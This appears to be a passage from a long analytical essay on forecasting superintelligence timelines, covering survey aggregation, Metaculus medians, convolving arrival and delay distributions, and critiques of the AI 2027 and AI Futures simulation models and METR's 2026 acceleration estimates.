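AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the 50% date is now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years from the survey |
|---|---|---|
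| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives no 10% date or other near-term probability, and its earlier 50% date doesn't imply an earlier 10% date. In the 2023 survey, the 10% point was 4 years away and the 50% point 24 years away. In the new survey, the 50% point is 18 years after 2024, so at the same ratio the 10% point would be 3 years after 2024, which is 2027 again. The median could therefore move five years earlier without changing the 10% date, the best-known near-term figure. This calculation uses rounded years, and the real curve may well have changed shape.

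The sample may also bias near-term estimates. The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their underrepresentation lowers the mean probability for the first few years and has less effect on the 50% date, because the earliest forecasters contribute most to the probability in those first years. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

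### Metaculus and the recency-weighted median

The surveys pool everyone's answers once, while Metaculus pools its users' forecasts continuously. It describes the result, called the Community Prediction, as a median weighted by recency. To find a weighted median, one sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until reaching the forecast that brings the sum to half the total weight. Metaculus excludes bots' forecasts by default.

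Suppose Dora has just updated her forecast and gets an invented weight of 3, while Emil and Freya have older forecasts with invented weights of 1 each. Dora has three fifths of the total weight, so the weighted median for the first year is her 8.3%. If Freya had updated last instead, the median would be 0.03%. A weighted mean would vary only between 2.0% and 5.4%. With hundreds of forecasters, the median moves much more smoothly, but a change in the Community Prediction may still reflect who has updated recently as well as what people think.

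In an example from Metaculus's documentation, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has lowered their forecast.

Recency weighting probably helps when there is real news, since a forecast made before a major advance should count less than one made after it. But it can also exaggerate the effect of the news on the combined forecast, because people who were impressed return to raise their forecasts, while people who weren't may leave theirs unchanged and be given less weight. Metaculus has a button for reaffirming an unchanged forecast, which reduces this problem to the extent that unimpressed users press it.

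Using the median affects early probabilities more than the weighting does. Metaculus wants the Community Prediction to be fairly insensitive to outliers, but a median can also hide the views of a large minority. If 70% of forecasters give superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving next year and the other 30% give it 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 15.7%. A user who sees 1% can't tell whether nearly everyone agrees or almost a third of forecasters think the chance is much higher.

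Medians can also fail to add up. The documentation warns that Community Predictions within a question group need not sum to 100%, even if only one of the outcomes can happen. Dora, Emil and Freya show how large the gap can be:

| | Within 4 years | Years 5 to 16 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Emil | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| Freya | 2% | 23% | 76% |
| Median | 24% | 42% | 24% |

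The medians for each period sum to about 90%, and the missing 10% or so doesn't belong to any particular period. Taking the median cumulative probability at each date and subtracting it from the median at the next date is safer. This gives 51% for years 5 to 16 and a total of 100%.

The documentation generally describes the Community Prediction as a median, but for question groups it says "a median or a weighted aggregate". Anyone reading an early probability off a date question's curve needs to know which rule produced it. If the rule is a weighted average of the users' curves, the early part will behave like the mean, and a few forecasters with short timelines can account for most of the early probability.

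Metaculus's track record is little help in choosing a rule for small probabilities. Until November 2024, the site also published the Metaculus Prediction, which used a more elaborate model to calibrate and weight each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the simpler Community Prediction. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.) Errors in small probabilities barely change this score. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of 3.4% scores worse than a forecast of 1% by an average of only 0.0006. Showing which of two such forecasts was better would take several hundred resolved questions about similarly unlikely events.

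## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Most of the forecasts described so far are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AGI or some other milestone short of superintelligence, so they give only upper limits on the probability that superintelligence arrives by a given date. To turn a limit into an estimate, an analyst also needs a probability distribution for the delay between the milestone and superintelligence.

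### Adding two uncertain times

Superintelligence arrives within t years if the first milestone arrives after some shorter time s and the delay then takes no longer than the t − s years that remain. If the delay has the same distribution whenever the first milestone arrives, adding up the possibilities gives

F_ASI(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) G(t − s) ds

Here f is the density for the first milestone, and G(d) is the probability that the delay is shorter than d years. This operation is a *convolution*.

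A reader can do a rougher version by hand, one year at a time. Take an invented forecast that gives the first milestone a 5% chance of arriving in year 1, 8% in year 2 and 10% in year 3, or 23% in total. Suppose also that it always arrives at the start of a year. Arrival in year 1 then leaves three years for the delay, arrival in year 2 leaves two, and arrival in year 3 leaves one. The chance of superintelligence by the end of year 3 is

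5% × G(3) + 8% × G(2) + 10% × G(1)

Adding percentiles is easier but gives the wrong answer. Suppose the time to the first milestone and the delay after it each follow an exponential distribution with a median of 8 years. The median of the total is 19.4 years, not the 16 years given by adding the medians. The error is worse at the early end. Each wait has a 10th percentile of 1.2 years, but the chance that the two together take less than 2.4 years is about 2%, not 10%, because both waits generally have to be unusually short.

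Multiplying two stated probabilities, by contrast, gives too low a figure. Scott Alexander puts a 25% chance on AGI arriving by 2027, and a 25% chance on AI actually doing half of all knowledge-work jobs less than three years after AGI arrives. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten multiplied the two and got a 1-in-16 chance (about 6%) of that much automation by 2030. This is a lower limit, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 or 2029 and spread faster. Including those cases gives about 8%, if probability is spread evenly between Alexander's stated points.

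### Three stated delays

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. The invitees came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited AI authors.

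Müller and Bostrom also used the name HLMI, but for a weaker milestone than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of it, and 75% within 30 years.

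The most cited authors gave medians of 5% and 50%, compared with 15% and 90% for people from the conferences on general intelligence, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents. The mean answer for two years was 19%, almost double the median. The survey also specified the years and asked for probabilities, a format that produced lower near-term figures in the AI Impacts surveys.

In June 2026, Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten how long it would take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. He gave a 25% chance that this would take under 2 years, 50% under 10 and 75% under 50.

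The shortest of the three delays comes from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. It starts from an *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff, and ends at superintelligence as the group defines it. In the group's December 2025 post, Lifland put the chance of a delay under one year at 30% and under three years at 60%. He raised these figures from his simulation's 26% and 43%, mainly because the simulation left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because laboratories with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power.

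The table applies each delay to the invented forecast. Asterisks mark figures calculated by spreading probability evenly between the stated points. The last column is also calculated.

| Delay estimate | Starting milestone | Under 1 year | Under 2 years | Under 3 years | Superintelligence by end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (medians) | Most professions, typical human level | 5%* | 10% | 12%* | 1.9% |
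| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 12.5%* | 25% | 28%* | 4.7% |
| Lifland | All coding at an AI project | 30% | 45%* | 60% | 9.6% |

The first milestone has a 23% chance of arriving in the same three years, so treating it as superintelligence overstates the probability of superintelligence by a factor of 2.4 to 12. The factor is larger for shorter windows. By the end of year 1, the first milestone has a 5% chance of having arrived, while superintelligence has a 1.5% chance with Lifland's delay and a 0.25% chance with Müller and Bostrom's.

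The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because the three delays start from different milestones. An Automated Coder would probably arrive before AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and Lifland's delay includes the time between them. If his delay were measured from AGI, it would be shorter and the 9.6% would be higher. An arrival forecast for the Automated Coder would probably start with higher probabilities than 5%, 8% and 10%. An analyst should use a delay that starts from the same milestone as the arrival forecast and preferably comes from the same forecaster.

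The choice of end point also affects the result. Alexander separately estimates the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though not necessarily one AI for all of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under 1 year, 50% under 4 years and 75% under 10 years. Using these estimates raises the three-year probability from 4.7% to 7.3%. This milestone seems closer to superintelligence in the sense used here, because it is defined by ability and requires no particular rate of technological progress.

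### Checking the arithmetic

Putting every arrival at the start of a year simplifies the calculation but leaves too much time for the delay to elapse. The next table shows the results if the first milestone is equally likely to arrive at any point within a year. In the last row, arrivals are again at the start of the year, but a lognormal curve through the stated delays replaces the straight lines.

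| Assumption | Müller and Bostrom | Alexander | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year, straight lines | 1.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| Any time of year, straight lines | 1.4% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Start of year, lognormal | 2.0% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

The start-of-year assumption makes the results about a third too high. The shape of the delay curve hardly affects them, because all three sources give a probability for a delay of one or two years, which is the range the calculation uses.

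The choice of average matters more. Using the mean answers from Müller and Bostrom's survey instead of the medians raises the probability from 1.9% to 3.5%. Using only the most cited authors' medians lowers it from 1.9% to 1.0%.

Metaculus forecasters have also estimated the delay from a "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had 320 forecasters and a median of 30 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from 8 months to 10 years, and 12% of it lay beyond 50 years. Applying this delay to the invented forecast in the same way as the others gives 9.0%, which is close to Lifland's result. Applying it to an AGI forecast with a demanding definition would be a mistake, because the delay is measured from weak AGI, which is easier to reach.

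### Arguments for a short delay

The main argument is that AI can do AI research. Once it can replace researchers, laboratories could run very many copies of it, and each improvement would make the next come sooner.

How quickly human-level AI leads to superintelligence depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and superintelligence needs five of them. All five take 2.8 years if each takes 70% as long as the last, or 7.4 years if each takes 20% longer. The AI Futures Project used roughly the first ratio in its older model for *AI 2027*. The second is the middle case in its December 2025 model when better judgement about which experiments to run is the only source of improvement. Growth in computing power would shorten both times.

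Alexander also argues from past progress. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and the gap between an expert and the best human is smaller. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year.

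Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

That condition is far from certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. A doubling of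 speed with people still in charge is some evidence for a short delay, but it doesn't show that the next doubling will take less time.

### Arguments for a long delay

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. A laboratory that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share.

METR's findings give some support to this objection. Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the models improved only about 1.9 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because the employees were describing the newest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year. They may also have overestimated, as programmers did in an earlier METR study. But even if the true productivity gain is half their estimate, most of the extra work is not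 turning into faster progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one plausible reason.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario team's reply. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no more computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Small gains like these compound, and the team calculated that they would lead to superintelligence in about a year. The team has since become less sure. Its December 2025 model gave only a 38% chance that the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as short as the median in its earlier model.

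Training data may also run short. AI can learn from a great deal of human work at ordinary and expert level, but there is none beyond the level of the best humans. Alexander adds that an AI's skills can be very uneven, so a system might beat experts in a direct contest and still make mistakes that rule out work of genius.

Real-world testing could take the longest. New technology usually depends on many people using and adjusting earlier technology. Alexander notes that if each step needs more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of steps into one year. He also points out that technological progress has already sped up by many orders of magnitude since ancient times, so another large increase is possible in principle.

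This last argument applies mainly to definitions that require real-world results. An AI could far exceed the best humans at cognitive tasks while its first new factory was still under construction. That helps explain why Alexander's median delay is 10 years for AI that transforms technology and 4 years for AI that outthinks geniuses.

### When arrival and delay depend on each other

The convolution formula assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the first milestone arrives, but the arguments above suggest that it does. If AI is very good at speeding up AI research, the first milestone comes sooner and the delay after it is shorter. If computing power is a severe bottleneck, the milestone comes later and the delay is longer. If so, treating the milestone's date and the delay as independent makes the near-term probability of superintelligence too low.

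Suppose, for example, that there is a 25% chance that AI greatly speeds up research and a 75% chance that it helps only a little.

| | Large speed-up (25%) | Small speed-up (75%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone in year 1 | 14% | 2% | 5% |
| First milestone in year 2 | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| First milestone in year 3 | 22% | 6% | 10% |
| Delay under 1 year | 35% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Delay under 2 years | 70% | 10% | 25% |
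| Delay under 3 years | 75% | 12.5% | 28% |

The overall column has the same arrival forecast as before and the same delay as Alexander's. Treating the two as independent gave a 4.7% chance of superintelligence by the end of year 3. Calculating each case separately gives 32% with a large speed-up and 1% with a small one. The weighted average is 8.8%, nearly double the earlier result.

In principle the effect could be much larger. With these two overall distributions, the chance of superintelligence within three years could be anywhere from 0%, if every early arrival of human-level AI were followed by a long delay, to 23%, if every early arrival were followed by a short enough delay. Forecasters who publish separate curves for arrival and delay don't specify where in the possible range their forecast falls.

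In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay between human-level AI and superintelligence tends to be shorter when human-level AI arrives early. Each doubling of research speed took at most 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that produced a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this link comes from the group's choice to correlate how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at choosing experiments.

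Daniel Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation is positive. If the first milestone takes a long time to reach, the world will have far more computing power by then. The first methods to reach it may also use that power very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. Later arrivals would then have shorter delays, and assuming independence would make the near-term probability too high. This could well be true of arrivals several decades away, but computing power has much less time to build up within the next three years, so a positive correlation seems more likely over that period.

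The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, in response to METR's assessment, is consistent with that. Evidence of faster research both brought the first milestone forward and implied a short delay after it. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Lifland's median for an AI that can fully automate AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's 35–65% chance of expert-level AI (TED-AI) before 2028 is right only if the step from automated AI research in 2027 to TED-AI takes less than a year in at least that share of cases. Lifland gave his 30% and 60% eleven months earlier and would probably give higher numbers now.

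Mowshowitz thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is a little less likely than not. He uses "superintelligence" for both that milestone and later ones, so a reader who took his estimate as the probability of superintelligence in the stronger sense would leave out the delay between the two.

Forecasters can allow for dependence without building a model if an interviewer asks about the delay for a particular arrival date, such as "If AGI arrives in year 3, how likely is superintelligence within a year of it?" In the two-case example, the consistent answer is 21.5%, compared with 12.5% when no arrival date is given. The consistent answers for years 1 and 2, with three and two years allowed, are 56% and 47.5%. Multiplying each answer by the probability that AGI arrives in that year (5% for year 1, 8% for year 2 and 10% for year 3) and adding the results gives the correct total of 8.8%.

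## Forecasts produced by simulation models

Lifland took his figures for the delay to superintelligence from a simulation and then adjusted them, and he forecasts arrival dates in the same way. In this kind of simulation, called a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the forecaster gives a distribution for each uncertain input, such as how fast AI is improving and how much more it must improve. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability for any window is the share of runs in which the arrival date falls within it.

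The analyst no longer has to fit a curve to three percentiles, because the simulation runs give a probability for the first year directly. But that probability still depends on assumed distributions, which now describe the model's inputs instead of the arrival date.

### A small simulation

Suppose that some measure of AI's ability must double 12 more times before superintelligence arrives, and that each doubling takes 8 months. Both numbers are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each a lognormal distribution. The 80% intervals are about 5 to 30 doublings and 3 to 20 months. One run might draw 9 doublings of 11 months each and arrive after 99 months. Another might draw 4 doublings of 3 months each and arrive after 12. These inputs are invented, and they reproduce the reference forecast, with 25%, 50% and 75% of runs arriving within 4, 8 and 16 years. (All figures for this simulation are calculations.)

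Superintelligence arrives in the first year in about 215 of the 10,000 runs, or 2.2%. Another 10,000 runs would usually give between 185 and 245, so sampling error matters little. The width of the input intervals matters much more. Narrowing the interval for the doubling time from 3–20 months to 4–16 months leaves the median at 8 years but halves the first-year probability to 1.1%.

The forecaster might also think that each doubling will take less time than the one before, which would make growth *superexponential*, or faster than exponential. The table shows the results if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, first in all runs and then in only 45% of them.

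| Runs | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exponential | 2.2% | 25% | 50% | 8.0 years |
| All superexponential | 3.8% | 45% | 77% | 4.4 years |
| 55% exponential, 45% superexponential | 2.9% | 34% | 62% | 6.0 years |

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a model of this kind with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a project would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as skilled as its best one and working 30 times as fast. One version extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each run randomly drew a doubling time for the horizon and the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Simulated progress also sped up during the run to account for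 AI's help with AI research.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 45% of the runs assumed exponential growth, 45% superexponential growth and 10% slower than exponential growth. According to the AI Futures Project, with every other input at its median, the model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028, 20 months later, for exponential growth.

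Lifland's main argument for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. He set the strength of the effect mainly from intuitions like this one, before checking what they implied for the model, and gave some weight to past data.

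This is a fair argument that growth becomes superexponential at some point. But it provides little evidence about whether that happens within two years or twenty, and the near-term probability depends on that timing.

### Does current ability matter?

Critics who ran the published code in 2025 found that the early part of the forecast barely depended on how capable AI already was. When they set the current horizon to a tiny fraction of a second, the superexponential runs still reached the forecast milestone within a few years.

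The arithmetic explains why. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less, the total is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D

All the doublings together never take more than ten times as long as the first, however many are needed. The next table assumes that D is 5 months and that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years. It leaves out AI's help with research, and all the figures are calculations.

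| Current horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 30 | 150 months | 48 months |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 8 hours | 9 | 45 months | 31 months |

Making AI about a million times less capable delays the arrival of superintelligence by 100 months in an exponential run but by only 15 months in a superexponential one.

Lifland first defended the similar early percentiles, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He said he had chosen the superexponential settings with the actual horizon in mind and would have made rapid acceleration much less likely if the horizon had started lower. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast for the horizon AI had in 2025, but it means that nobody can update the forecast by entering a new measurement without also revising the settings. If the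 horizon doubles from 4 hours to 8, a superexponential run should arrive 5 months sooner, because one 5-month doubling is finished. Rerunning the model with the old settings brings it forward by only 2 months.

### The share of superexponential runs

A related objection was that the superexponential runs, 40–45% of the total, determined everything from the 5th percentile to the median. This is nearly right if they all arrive before any others. With a 45% share, the model's 5th percentile is then the 11th percentile of the superexponential runs (5 divided by 45), and the other runs have no effect until the 45th percentile. The median still depends partly on the other runs, because they make up the last five points before it. If the two groups overlap, the superexponential runs have less influence. In the small simulation above, they make up 45% of all runs and 59% of those that arrive within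 four years.

The forecasters replied that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Their revised 2025 model gave roughly 25–40%. The assumption of superexponential growth could therefore account for more than half of the near-term probability, and a reader who rejects it has reason to use a much lower figure.

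Critics also suspected double counting. METR's trend had recently steepened, which might show that growth is superexponential or that AI was already speeding up research, but it can't fully support both. Lifland regards the two as separate effects, and told AXRP that his belief in eventual superexponential growth doesn't depend much on past data. That avoids the double counting but leaves the belief with less evidence.

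### Lognormal doubling times

The other version of the April model estimated when AI would saturate a set of research-engineering tasks and then how long the remaining steps would take. One of its inputs was a doubling time, which had a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 18 months. A critic argued that a lognormal gives far too much probability to very short doubling times and that an inverse Gaussian would be better. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity that drifts upwards with random jolts takes to reach a given level.

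The table compares the two, first with the spread used in the paper and then with a narrower one, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. All four distributions have a mean of 8 months, and the figures are calculations.

| Distribution of the doubling time | Median | Under 3 days | Under 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, as in the model | 3.0 months | 0.7% | 22% |
| Inverse Gaussian, same spread | 2.1 months | 0.03% | 29% |
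| Lognormal, narrower | 5.6 months | almost 0 | 1.9% |
| Inverse Gaussian, narrower | 5.4 months | almost 0 | 1.2% |

With the same mean and spread, the lognormal gives more probability than the inverse Gaussian only to doubling times below about 11 days. It gives less total probability to doubling times below one month, so switching to the inverse Gaussian would not have removed the early arrivals. Lifland plotted the two distributions and thought they looked very similar.

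The critic later reworded the objection, saying this input's distribution was so wide that the uncertainty itself was producing the early arrivals. That version is sound. The model's mean doubling time was 8 months, but its most likely doubling time was about 13 days. Narrowing the distribution cuts the share of runs with a doubling time under a month from 22% to 1.9%, a far larger change than switching families makes.

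An analyst can check whether an input's range is too wide by judging whether its values in the fastest 5% of runs are believable.

### The December 2025 model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the April model with the AI Futures Model. The new model measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms and data. It simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI's own work contribute to progress. It forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, then an AI that can replace all the human researchers, and finally superintelligence.

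With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay to four changes:

- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug
- about one year from new estimates of the inputs, mainly those for time horizons
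- about one year from slower expected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from recognising that research needs computing power for experiments

The near-term probability fell by more than the shift in the median suggests. The new model gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the date at which the old model gave 50%. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

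Superexponential growth remained important. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives it a probability of about 90%, but with a wide range for its strength. If each doubling takes 99% as long as the last, 12 doublings take 11.4 times as long as the first, close to the 12 times of exponential growth. If each takes 90% as long, they take 7.2 times as long. (Both multiples are calculations.) Daniel Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034. The exponential version moved forward to 2030 when he used the faster horizon growth of recent years, with a doubling time of about four months.

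The model's arrival dates are right-skewed partly because the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow. The project explained to a reader that, because of this slowdown, runs in which superintelligence does not arrive in the early years have arrival dates spread over many later ones.

### Adjusting the results by judgement

The forecasters adjust the model's output before settling on a final forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027.

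Measured from the end of 2025, the three percentiles are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. If they came from a lognormal, both halves would have the same σ:

ln(6.5 / 1.5) / 1.28 = 1.14

ln(59 / 6.5) / 1.28 = 1.72

No single lognormal fits all three points of Lifland's forecast. A curve fitted to the lower half gives a 5% chance of an Automated Coder within the first year, and one fitted to the upper half gives 14%. The 5% is the better estimate, because the 14% depends on what Lifland expects of the 2080s. Fitting one curve to all three points would give a figure between the two and could hide the mismatch.

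Moving the median changed the near-term probabilities more than moving the 90th percentile did. If the lower half of the distribution had kept a σ of 1.14, a median of late 2030 would have given a first-year probability of about 8% instead of 5%.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, which raised the probability of arrival in the following year. Lifland was also allowing for errors in the model, but his adjustment lowered the near-term probability.

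Lifland had some evidence for moving to a later date. When the April 2025 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, his own median was 2030, and by the end of 2025 his date looked better. But one such success is weak evidence, and the next big surprise favored an earlier date.

### Modes, medians and median inputs

Newspapers including the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old mode with its new results. According to the AI Futures Project, the new date the newspapers used came from a single run with every input set to its median.

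A run with median inputs does not give the mode of the arrival dates or, in general, their median. In the small simulation, superintelligence arrives in such a run after 8 years if growth is exponential and after 4.8 years if it is superexponential. The median of the mixed runs is 6 years.

The newspapers also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the group's website used Lifland's inputs by default at the time and said so in a note. The group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. The reported delay therefore combined a change of statistic and a change of forecaster with the real change in opinion. Readers also could not use it to work out a probability for the next few years, since neither date comes with one.

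### The 2026 updates

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. In August, the group added two other ways of estimating the arrival date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

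A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and that would delay it to spring 2030. (These two dates are calculations.)

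Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. Although he guessed the inputs before seeing the results, he chose them all himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

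He also used a comparison of actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Lifland and colleagues published these AC percentiles on 16 August. The last column is calculated from the lower half of each distribution.

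| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 40% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 26% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 13% |

Kokotajlo's percentiles fit a lognormal well, with a σ of about 0.85 both below and above the median. Lifland's percentiles fit one even less well than before, with a σ of 1.1 below the median and 2.0 above it.

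Halstead had also adjusted his model's output. The model gave a 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

Combining Lifland's August curve for the Automated Coder with the delay he gave in December 2025 gives about an 8% chance of superintelligence before mid-August 2028. The calculation is rough because it combines forecasts made eight months apart and assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo is much more confident that superintelligence will arrive soon. In October, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, said he gave it a chance of around 50% by 2029.

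### Keeping only the runs that match the evidence

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen from about 15 to about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate surprised the forecasters, since even Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November.

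The group then discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7. This is a standard way to update a simulation, and it gave a median of February 2027 for the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete. Requiring the runs to match a smaller effect in May 2026 as well gave a later date. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
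|---|---|
| Simulation, matching runs only | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, linear trend | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Every author concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

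Discarding runs makes the forecast depend heavily on the accuracy of the measurement. In the small simulation, the doubling time had a median of 8 months. If a new study measures it at 3 months, the matching runs give a 6.5% chance of arrival in the first year, up from 2.2%. If the study measures it at 5 months, the chance falls to 1.3%, even though progress is faster than expected, because the result also rules out the very short doubling times that produced many of the early arrivals. A study too imprecise to distinguish 3 months from 5 therefore leaves the first-year probability uncertain by a factor of five.

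METR's measurement, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, is at least that uncertain. If fewer than 4% of runs match, the new forecast also depends on unusual combinations of inputs, which the forecasters probably thought about least. They think the model may have been wrong and were still looking for the reason when they published.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, says that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear, though someone who looked only at its public models could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

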